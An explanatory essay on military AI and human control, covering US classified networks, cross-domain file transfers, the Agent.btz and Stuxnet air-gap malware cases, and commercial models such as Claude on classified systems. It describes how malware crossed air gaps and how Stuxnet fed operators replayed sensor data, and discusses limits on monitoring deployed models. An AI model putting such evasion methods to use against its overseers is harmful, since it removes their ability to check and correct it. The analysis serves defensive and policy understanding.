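# Military AI: isolation, secrecy and human control of defence systems

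## Military networks, classification and the meaning of human control

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, write code, plan supplies, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and fire on them. Much of it runs on networks separate from the public internet, and governments keep many details of how it works secret. Officials who defend its use commonly say that the network is cut off, the system's workings are classified, and a human decides. They often give these assurances together, which makes it easy to mistake the three for one. Does cutting a military AI system off from public networks and keeping it secret also keep it under human control?

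Isolating a military system or keeping it secret does not by itself put it under human control. Isolation concerns the paths by which data and commands can reach a system, secrecy concerns who may know about it, and control concerns who decides what it does and whether that person could in practice decide otherwise. An air-defence computer with no outside connection that fires whenever its radar picks up a fast object would be isolated, but nobody would control the shot. Secrecy and isolation can also occur separately, since a secret project can run on machines that connect to the internet, and an isolated network can run software that anyone can buy.

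Governments have a good argument for isolating military AI systems and keeping their details secret. A commander does not control a system that an enemy can enter and alter, and an enemy who has studied a system's weak points can feed it inputs that fool it. Isolation and secrecy protect human control against outsiders, but not against the system's own mistakes or an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen.

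### Classification and access

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Unauthorised disclosure of secret information could seriously damage national security, and disclosure of top secret information could do even greater damage. Some intelligence is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is available only to people the government has admitted to a particular compartment. Agencies must also safeguard "controlled unclassified information", which ranks below these levels and is not legally classified.

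To see classified material, a person must hold a security clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and need the information for a lawful and authorised government task, according to a Pentagon security checklist reproduced on cyber.trackr.live. The last condition, known as "need to know", limits the damage that one careless or disloyal person can do, but it also limits who can find faults. A cleared statistician who could quickly spot an error in a targeting model is not allowed to examine it unless her work requires it.

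### Three networks

The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses separate networks for information of different sensitivity. Its network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists the main three in its *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide*: NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data, and JWICS for top secret and compartmented data.

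NIPRNet connects to the internet through gateways known as Internet Access Points. An organisation may have to register its application on a whitelist before the gateways let it exchange data with the internet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes two other networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, as air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks.

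An isolated network can still be large. SIPRNet has roughly half a million users across many US agencies and some foreign partners. Customers for its secret cloud services include federal agencies, mission partners' secret networks, and contractors who run secret systems for the Pentagon. If someone carries a harmful file past the boundary at one office, the file is then on a network that all these users share, although internal defences may still stop it from spreading.

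### What isolation means physically

Inside a secure building, SIPRNet has its own cables, switches and computers, and no wire connects them to the NIPRNet equipment in the same room. In some operations centres, the screens have coloured borders, green for NIPRNet and red for SIPRNet, so that staff can see at a glance which network they are using.

Between sites, the Pentagon relies on encryption to keep secret traffic separate. DISA defines the defence network as a mix of owned and leased telecommunications, so secret traffic may cross lines that also carry other customers' data. An encryption device scrambles the traffic before it leaves a site, and a matching device at the far end restores it. Someone who taps the line gets only scrambled data. This isolation depends on the encryption keys and the devices that hold them. The network also depends on the carrier, because an outsider could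 still cut the cable.

Strictly, an "air gap" means that no network connection exists between a system and the outside, so data moves only when somebody carries it. The term is also used loosely for networks that exchange data through a controlled electronic transfer point. The difference matters because a network that took in no data would soon be useless. Its users need maps, weather data, intelligence reports and software updates, most of which come from less secret sources.

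The electronic transfer point is a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that connects networks of different classification. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) distinguishes two types. An access solution lets a person view several networks from one device without moving data between them. A transfer solution moves data between networks and enforces security rules as it does so. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists the usual parts, including "guards" that control what crosses, content filters, and data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction.

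Pentagon units normally have to choose a cross-domain solution from an approved list, and a risk committee has to authorise the specific flow of information between the networks involved. Anyone who finds a cross-domain solution running without approval must alert the chain of command at once. For an urgent operational need, the chair of the responsible working group can grant interim approval, within 24 to 48 hours when necessary, and the full review comes afterwards.

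Removable media, such as discs and USB drives, are the older route. Under the Pentagon checklist copied in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), administrators must by default disable writing to removable media on every SIPRNet machine, and may enable it only with specific approval. The authorising official must also have approved each person who transfers data, and a security manager must keep a list of their names. The checklist exempts urgent, short-term tactical operations where no fixed facility exists yet. These particular rules deal with secrets leaving on a disc, not with the separate danger of a disc bringing something in.

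### One file, from the internet to a secret network

For years, a Pentagon programmer who needed software from a public website on SIPRNet usually burned it onto a CD and loaded it on a secret machine by hand. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes the replacement, an Amazon cross-domain service that links the unclassified and secret halves of a DISA "software factory", a shared workspace where teams build and test programs.

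1. The programmer downloads the file to a NIPRNet machine. It enters through an Internet Access Point.
2. The programmer places it in the unclassified half of the software factory and sends it for transfer.
3. A data diode passes it into an inspection zone. The link has no return path, so nothing in the zone can send an answer back.
4. Filters in the zone compare the file with a written policy and remove or reject whatever breaks the rules.
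5. A second diode passes the approved file into the secret network.
6. A user on the secret side installs it, and it runs with whatever permissions that user gives it.

The order of steps 3 to 5 comes from *Into the Breach*, a blog post by OPSWAT, which sells such equipment. Actual installations vary.

The weak point is step 4. The Pentagon's policy defines filtering as inspecting data in transit to determine whether it meets rules set in advance. Such a filter catches forbidden file types and known viruses, but it has no rule for a well-formed program that does what it is labelled as doing and also something else. In 2026 Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned reporters of a similar risk, though he was not describing a known breach. IBTimes UK reported him as saying that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently once someone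 moved it to a classified one without adequate review.

An AI model makes the difficulty worse. It crosses the boundary as a very large file of numbers, called weights. An inspector can confirm that the file is the one the company sent, but cannot reliably tell from the weights how the model will behave in every situation.

For transfers in the other direction, from a higher network to a lower one, the Department of Defense policy describes a review by a person who knows the subject and can tell whether the material may leave. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), from the agency that oversees security at defence contractors, has staff acknowledge that any disc made on a classified system counts as classified at that system's highest level unless they follow a set release procedure. The form authorises only a few simple formats for that procedure: plain text, web pages and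 three kinds of image. A reviewer can see everything in a text file, which nobody can do with a million-line program moving to the higher network.

### Impact Levels and accreditation

Much military software now runs in cloud data centres that companies operate for the government. The Pentagon assigns these services an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

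| Level | Data | How users reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Approved NIPRNet boundaries; some other customers use private or internet links |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or other approved secret circuits |

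The large step in isolation is from IL5 to IL6. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which follows an earlier edition of DISA's rules, describes an IL6 cloud as a closed environment, housed in buildings approved for classified work and connected only to SIPRNet. Public customers' data must be kept on physically separate machines. Federal agencies may share machines, with software separating them. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version from three regions more than 500 miles apart.

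DISA also expects the infrastructure of an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial product. This is sensible because the commercial version has had far more use and testing, but it also means that a flaw in the commercial design can appear in the secret copy, behind the air gap, without anyone having broken in.

Published accounts disagree about what Impact Level 7 (IL7) means. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with AI companies to run their models at both IL6 and IL7, but the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) connects it with highly restricted data, while Martin reports that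 both levels go only up to secret. Breaking Defense's reading is the most plausible, because IL6 already covers secret data and a second level with the same ceiling would have little purpose. The current DISA guide does not resolve the disagreement, because it leaves everything above secret to other policies. DISA once had a section on what lay beyond Level 6, but removed the text "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Outsiders can therefore use the guide to look up the Pentagon's requirements for a secret cloud, but not for an IL7 one.

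Before a system goes into use, someone must accept its risks, a step called accreditation. For a cloud service, this has two stages. First, DISA grants a provisional authorization, which it describes as an acknowledgement of risk after an evaluation. The authorization covers one named service, not the provider as a whole, and DISA can revoke it. Then the official responsible for the military application decides whether it may run on that service. For a network, that official can grant an authorization to operate, grant one with conditions, or allow testing only.

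These officials assess whether someone could steal the data, corrupt it or knock out the service. They don't assess the model's error rate, so a model that misreads one satellite image in twenty can sit on a properly accredited network. "Approved for classified use" describes where a system may run and what data it may hold. It takes a separate inquiry to establish whether the system's answers are good enough to act on and whether anyone can overrule them.

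### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's place in a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, someone switches the system on, but nobody supervises its individual actions. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on how much human judgment autonomous weapons require.

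The terms are much more useful for sorting machines than for judging them. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour and an officer who clicks "approve" on a list he has not read are both in the loop. The problem is worst with decision-support systems, which rank, propose or summarise. Because they leave the formal decision to a person, they always have a human in the loop, whatever that human does. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias, so approval can become routine even though the person's official role has not changed.

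Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which action is meant. A person who approves a list of targets but has no part in choosing the timing, weapon or route of the attacks is in the loop only for approving the list.

### Four checks on control

Human control can be assessed by checking separately whether a person has the authority to decide, enough information to decide well, enough time to use that information, and the power to stop or reverse what the system does. A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The cases that follow, from the malware that reached US military networks in 2008 to the AI-assisted strikes on Iran in 2026, are judged by these criteria.

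Authority comes from law, orders and contracts. The party that holds it is the one whose refusal is final. Sometimes the commander, the ministry, and the company that supplied the model and set terms for its use all have a claim. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account holds power that nobody granted. Isolation helps most against intruders, because it removes most of the ways they could get in.

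If an AI system shows an officer only a name, a location and a confidence score, he can agree with it or guess against it. To have good grounds for disagreeing, he needs the underlying evidence, preferably including a source that the same software did not process, and a fair idea of how often the system is wrong. Secrecy keeps an enemy from learning how to deceive the system, but it also reduces the number of people who could measure its error rate and tell the officer.

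Dividing the length of a shift by the number of proposals is often enough to estimate how long an officer has to rule on each one. With 100 proposals in an eight-hour shift, the officer has a little under five minutes for each. With 1,000, the officer has less than 30 seconds, including the time it takes to read the screen. Air-gapping the system or classifying it top secret does not give the officer more time.

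Whether people can stop or reverse an action depends on what the action is. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a controller can recall an aircraft. A missile may not accept an abort command, and a strike that has landed cannot be undone, so people need the chance to stop it early. It also depends on who can reach the machine. In the kind of secret cloud Microsoft describes, even the connections engineers use to change or shut down the service run only to SIPRNet. An engineer at the company's ordinary offices who discovers a dangerous fault in a model cannot withdraw the secret copy herself and has to tell someone with a clearance and access to the network.

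## Malware on isolated networks: the US military in 2008 and Natanz

In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through the Pentagon's secret and top secret networks. Newspapers reported an infection within weeks, but the Pentagon kept the details classified until William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described them in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto a US Central Command network, at a time when the command was directing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then spread undetected to both classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

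The drive was probably in routine use. Lynn said someone had used it to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the Pentagon's news report of his talk, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". But people on those networks needed files from outside and carried them across by hand, which also brought the worm across.

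### How Agent.btz got in

An analyst at the Finnish security firm F-Secure named the worm Agent.btz because the previous sample in the firm's series was Agent.bty. An infected computer copied the worm to every drive connected to it, and each of those drives could infect the next computer. The worm could exploit autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a drive as soon as the drive was plugged in. These methods were not sophisticated, and *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) identified Agent.btz as a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category.

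*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) is the fullest public account, based on interviews with two dozen current and former US officials and others who knew of the operation. The worm turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. In October, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found it on SIPRNet. It had also infected JWICS. Afghanistan had the most infections, and one likely explanation was that a soldier, official or contractor there had used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine.

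This differs from Lynn's account, in which a spy agency prepared the drive and the first infection happened in the Middle East. Investigators retrieved thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never found the one that started the outbreak. There is good evidence that somebody carried the worm in on a drive, but who did it, where it happened and whether anyone planned it are poorly established.

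### Operation Buckshot Yankee

A young NSA analyst detected the worm when it tried to contact its makers. It was sending signals, known as beacons, to an outside computer to get instructions on which files to take and how to send them. The analyst's team wrote a program that would recognise the beacons and reply with an order to shut down. To make sure that the reply would not disturb software that commanders were using in the field, the team first loaded a server onto a truck, drove it to a nearby DISA office and successfully tested the program there. Staff still had to take infected computers offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives.

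The whole clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. One difficulty was that nobody knew what was on the networks. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers there were and how they were configured, and after more than a month he still had no answer. Lynn later gave a figure of seven million devices on 15,000 networks. Strategic Command was supposed to play a key part in defending these machines but lacked the information to do so. The air gap could not make up for that, and may even have made the problem easier to ignore, since officials had assumed the classified networks were safe.

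In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide. The ban was a burden on troops, who used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, which broke news of the classified infection that month, reported that many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore drives full of crucial information on lanyards. The Pentagon relaxed the ban in February 2010, once it had other protections in place, but it still restricts removable media on SIPRNet.

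In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates also ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which put scattered network-defence units under one commander. It began work in May 2010. Paul Nakasone, who helped to set up the command and later led it, told a conference panel that the infection was "really the reason" for it, according to MeriTalk. He probably overstates the case slightly, because senior officers were considering such a merger before the worm appeared. According to Lynn, the Pentagon also began to hunt for intruders inside its own networks, on the assumption that some would always get past the boundary.

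These measures did little to guard against people with authorized access. In 2010 WikiLeaks began to publish a large collection of files from a classified US network. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst whose job gave her access to the files, was later convicted over the leak.

### Was it an attack, and did anything get out?

When Shachtman pressed Lynn on the worm's origin, Lynn repeated that it was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not say which one. US officials had suspected Russia almost from the beginning, and Russia called the allegation groundless. Some of the officers who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame any government. Shachtman also asked why a spy agency would use such a feeble tool. Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but argued that if even a weak program could do this much, the Pentagon needed a new strategy.

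The technical evidence about Agent.btz's origin is ambiguous. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Agent.btz shared log-file names and an encryption key with Turla, a spying program also called Snake. In 2023 the NSA and allied agencies attributed Snake to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service. However, researchers had published the shared key in 2008, so anyone could have copied it, and Kaspersky did not think the overlap proved a common origin. In 2011 Kaspersky detected Agent.btz on the machines of about 63,000 users in 147 countries. More of them were in Russia than in any other country, although this partly reflects where Kaspersky has customers.

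Russian speakers probably wrote the worm, but it is much less clear whether anyone aimed it at the Pentagon. If nobody did, the air gap was an even weaker defence than a targeted attack would suggest, because a common worm reached a top secret network without an enemy directing it there.

The air gap was better at keeping secrets in than at keeping malware out. Officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that Agent.btz ever reached its controllers or sent them a secret document. SIPRNet and JWICS had only very limited connections to the internet, so the worm's beacons had little chance of getting out. But one officer who took part in the operation told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had collected or whether any had left the networks.

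Agent.btz could also pass on information without a network. According to Kaspersky, when the worm could not reach the internet, it saved information about the infected computer in a file on the flash drive, which anyone who later got hold of the drive could collect. The makers of Red October, a separate spying program, evidently knew this, because their software searched drives for files that Agent.btz had left. Nobody has shown that US secrets leaked this way.

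### False readings at Natanz

Agent.btz looked for documents to steal, while Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to break machines. It targeted Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged responsibility.

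Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, whose tall rotors spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. The rotors were fragile and often failed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran coped by adding a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves closed to cut it off, and the rest of the group kept running. If gas pressure then rose too far, another valve opened to release it.

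An early version of Stuxnet infected the industrial computers that ran this protection system, each of which handled up to 984 centrifuges. Most of the time it let the real signals through, so the system worked as usual. Before an attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During the attack it played them back in a loop while it interfered with the valves and let the pressure build up. The plant's own software kept running on these false readings. A later, simpler version attacked the rotors by changing their speed.

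The operators in the control room therefore saw a plant that was running normally. They were on the loop in the ordinary sense, since they were watching and had the authority and time to shut the process down. But they had no reason to, and operators who see false data do not have control even if they are able to intervene. The automatic alarms failed too, because they relied on the same recorded readings.

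Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, which probably made the sabotage harder to notice. The control screens showed a working centrifuge as a green dot and a disconnected one as a grey dot, and staff were used to seeing grey dots. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. These routine failures also make it hard for outsiders to say how much damage Stuxnet did. The institute found that a major problem hit at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. The timing fits Stuxnet, but Langner warns that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause, since nobody outside Iran knows how many of the control computers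 were infected.

Malware from 2005 suggests that saboteurs had thought about false data even earlier. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described the malware, called fast16, in April 2026. It tampered with high-precision engineering calculations, and SecurityWeek reported evidence that the United States may have developed it. An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer, so fast16 spread to other computers too. In their report, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the researchers wrote that its makers wanted every machine in a facility to give an equivalent wrong answer. They added that checking the result on a truly separate system would have defeated it, according to Security Affairs' *Fast16*. They had not yet identified all the programs that fast16 targeted, so the exact purpose of the sabotage remains unknown.

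None of this malware attacked an AI model, so these cases don't show how easily someone could corrupt a model on a classified network, or whether anyone has tried. They are still relevant to the officer who has to approve what a model proposes. If someone alters the images before they reach the model, or its answers before they reach the screen, the officer is in the same position as the operators at Natanz. He would also struggle to notice the change if the model already made frequent mistakes. Asking a second copy of the same model would not help much, for the same reason that a second infected computer was no use against fast16.

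### Seventeen ways across the gap

Malware like Agent.btz and Stuxnet has appeared repeatedly. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all the publicly known malware built to work across air gaps and counted 17 families over about 15 years. Four of them came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and spied in some way, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET attributed them all to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and well-funded groups that usually work for governments.

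Most of these families have two parts. The attackers first infect an ordinary internet-connected computer, for instance with an email attachment. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware puts a hidden copy of itself on the drive. Once that person carries the drive to the isolated network, the second part runs there, collects files and saves them on the drive to be carried back. In rarer cases no internet-connected computer is involved, and the attackers seem to have had an accomplice inside the building.

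Researchers have also shown in laboratories that covert physical signals can carry data across an air gap, but ESET found no publicly documented attack that used them. It advised defenders to deal with USB drives first.

*Two never-before-seen tools, from same group, infect air-gapped devices* (Goodin, 2024) describes similar, more recent attacks by GoldenJackal, a hacking group that probably works for a government. From 2019 the group used one set of tools to steal data from isolated machines at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. It later built a largely different set and used it against a European Union government body. Building two such toolkits in five years takes money and patience, so GoldenJackal evidently thought the data was worth the effort.

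### What isolation buys

This is reasonable evidence in favour of air gaps. An attacker has to build special tools, get them onto the right person's drive and wait for that person to carry it to the isolated network. Stolen files come back just as slowly. About half of the malware families in ESET's survey could only send data out, so their makers could not give them new orders or correct a mistake once they were inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. These limits give defenders a large advantage over those of an ordinary network, where an intruder can look around, change plans and try again within minutes.

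Isolation protects less well against sabotage than against theft, because a saboteur who has worked out beforehand what his code should do only has to get it into the network, without getting any data out. Working that out takes detailed knowledge of the target, which Stuxnet's makers clearly had. Langner rejects the view that few others would have it, arguing that later attackers could reuse the methods without a government's resources. He also criticised the many organisations that responded to Stuxnet by recommending more air gaps, which he thought showed that they had not understood the attack.

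An air gap depends on what people plug in every day, so Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, treats isolation as an objective to keep working towards. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, said that air gapping gives extra protection but "is not a silver bullet", since it does not help with outdated systems or careless staff.

Isolation also makes an infection harder to find. Security companies discover much new malware because their products report suspicious files from customers' computers, but machines on an isolated network send no such reports. Several of the 17 families ran for many years before anyone exposed them, so there are probably others that no one has found.

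## Commercial AI models on US classified networks

Companies train commercial AI models on internet-connected computers, largely on text from the public web, so every such model on an air-gapped network had to be transferred there. It can then run without any outside connection, but any faults it had before the transfer remain.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

A company needs the government's permission to do classified work. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company also needs a classified data centre to run its model. Building one is slow and expensive, so it can use a host that already has one, either a cloud provider or a defence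 contractor. Oracle, for example, operates 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers that together support Impact Levels 2 to 6 and top secret work, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*.

| Step | What happens | What comes in from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Engineers load the model's weights, and the software that runs them, into a classified cloud region or a contractor's platform | The weights and the software |
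| Accreditation | Officials review the security risks and decide whether the system may operate | Documents about the product, but no connection |
| Connection | Engineers link the model to databases, search tools and other programs | Any new linking software, and a steady supply of data from less secret networks |
| Access | Cleared staff use the model through accounts on the classified network | Nothing |
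| Updates | The company supplies a new version, officials approve it and engineers install it | New weights or software each time |

Everyday use is the most isolated part of this process. When an analyst types a question, computers inside the classified region generate the answer, which appears on a screen attached to the same network. Anthropic cannot see what military users type. Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but the court found that Anthropic has no access to the scores and that the scoring system cannot block an answer.

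Updates still have to enter these isolated networks from outside. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports an Anthropic executive's statement to the court that the company's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a model. A new version needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider. This makes it hard for anyone at the company to slip in a harmful change, but it also delays repairs. If Anthropic corrects a fault for its commercial customers, the classified copy still has the fault until the correction is approved and transferred.

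OpenAI stays more involved under its arrangement. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs its models only in the cloud, operates and updates its own safety filters there, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. These filters may catch misuse that nobody at Anthropic would have seen. Each new filter is also another piece of outside software that has to cross the gap.

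### What Claude could and could not touch

In March 2026, after the Pentagon had decided to remove Claude, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described how the military had been using it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said it was more like a chatbot than an agent that could move freely around a network. Claude was layered on top of existing software and available only in certain tightly controlled places, where it turned very large flows of unstructured information into readable intelligence. The military also used it to write memos and help draft battle plans.

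Claude had no connection to "effectors", the military's term for anything that produces an effect in the physical world, such as a weapon. If it recommended a strike, a person had to read the recommendation and give the order through another system. This separation is a safeguard because a model with no link to a missile launcher cannot fire it, however badly the model malfunctions, and the person in between has a chance to stop a mistake.

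Claude's lack of a connection to weapons is a weaker safeguard for the quality of the decision. If an officer relies on Claude's one-page summary of 2,000 intercepted messages, and it leaves out the one that shows a building is a school, he may give the order to attack himself without knowing that the target is a school. US forces also used Claude through a Palantir system to help choose targets in Iran, even though it had no connection to weapons.

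The separation between model and weapon depends on how engineers connect the software, so a later project can change it. Agent Network, one of the Pentagon's priority projects for 2026, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The project's published description does not specify which of those steps an agent could carry out without a person's approval.

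### The push for speed

Anthropic made Claude available on US classified networks in late 2024, for data classified up to secret, through a platform run by Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems. Pentagon users received Claude Gov in March 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but only Anthropic's models were then integrated into classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

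In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, which orders officials to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This ability becomes a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials are to speed up authorizations to operate. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

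The best argument for this is that delay is also dangerous. New models have generally been more capable than the ones they replace, so a year of security reviews can leave an analyst with a tool that makes mistakes its successor would have avoided. Meanwhile, an adversary who adopts the newer model has the advantage. Slow systems also waste time. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who criticise the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, still call the removal of many of the old barriers long overdue.

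In practice the Pentagon has found it hard to move this fast, even on its unclassified network. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal for commercial models. In June the company expected it to appear in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. The delay suggests that the Pentagon could meet the 30-day target for a new supplier only by cutting the time it now spends on checks. It doesn't prove that the target is impossible, because updating a model already in place is faster than adding a supplier.

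### From one supplier to eight

In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told AI executives that the military wanted their models at every classification level. *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, a Decoder article relaying a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic's Claude was still the only one available on classified networks. Later that month the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's removal because of a dispute over the terms of use, so it needed replacements quickly.

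On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for work at IL6 and IL7. OpenAI and Google are best known for their own models, while Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. He also said the group included suppliers of open-source models, which customers can run and modify without the developer.

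At the time of the announcement, some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when their models would be available, Breaking Defense reported. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters. Users of Maven, the Palantir system that had included Claude, now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

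Michael has argued that depending on one supplier was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes from month to month and the military could have been tied to one that fell behind. The argument is strong, since a single supplier can also raise its prices, go bankrupt or refuse a contract, and a serious fault in its model would affect every office that used it.

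Having several suppliers can also help people catch mistakes. Kahn told DefenseScoop that users who can compare models learn more quickly that the systems differ in accuracy and speed. An officer who doubts one company's summary can ask another company's model to read the same documents, which is a better check than asking a second copy of the first model. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can share errors.

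Operators learn through experience which of a model's answers to double-check. Kahn warned that after a switch from Claude, they might still look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She was talking about a single forced change. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, operators could have to learn a new model's weaknesses every few months, and the officer approving the model's proposals would have less idea of how often it was wrong.

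### Training models on secrets

The models now on classified networks can read secret documents but do not learn from them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train special military versions on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would happen in accredited data centres on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials planned to first try the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

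Training a model on classified data is attractive because it could make the model more accurate. A model trained on thousands of old battlefield assessments may recognise a pattern that no public text describes. But training also removes a control over who sees what. When a model only reads documents, the surrounding software can check a user's clearance before providing each file. Training mixes the contents of many files into the same weights, which have no labels that software could use to separate them again.

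If the whole Pentagon used one model trained on classified data, people could get information from it that they had no clearance to see, according to Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google and is cited in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. For example, if the training data included an intelligence unit's reports about an informant, a logistics officer who asked about security in the informant's town might receive a detail from them. Neither the officer nor the model's operators would necessarily recognise it as secret. The air gap would not prevent this leak, because the intelligence unit and the officer would be on the same side of it.

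The Pentagon could train a separate model for each compartment and let only people admitted to that compartment use it. This would probably prevent most such leaks, but it would cost more and leave each model with less training data, which defeats part of the purpose.

A similar problem can arise without any training. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units would soon be unready to fight, even if no single document contained that assessment. Checking permissions file by file would not catch this, because the user might be entitled to see every file but not the conclusion.

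### Errors and flawed software

A model makes the same mistakes on an isolated computer as on a connected one. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but models still make this type of error. This is awkward for military users because a false answer can be as fluent and precise as a true one. For example, a model gives an invented grid reference to the same number of digits as a real one.

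Isolation can make such errors harder to correct. A model with no link to the web cannot look up a recent event unless someone has brought the information onto its network. Its maker also cannot watch for failures, just as security companies receive no warnings from infected machines on an isolated network. The maker learns of a bad answer only if a cleared user notices it and is allowed to report it.

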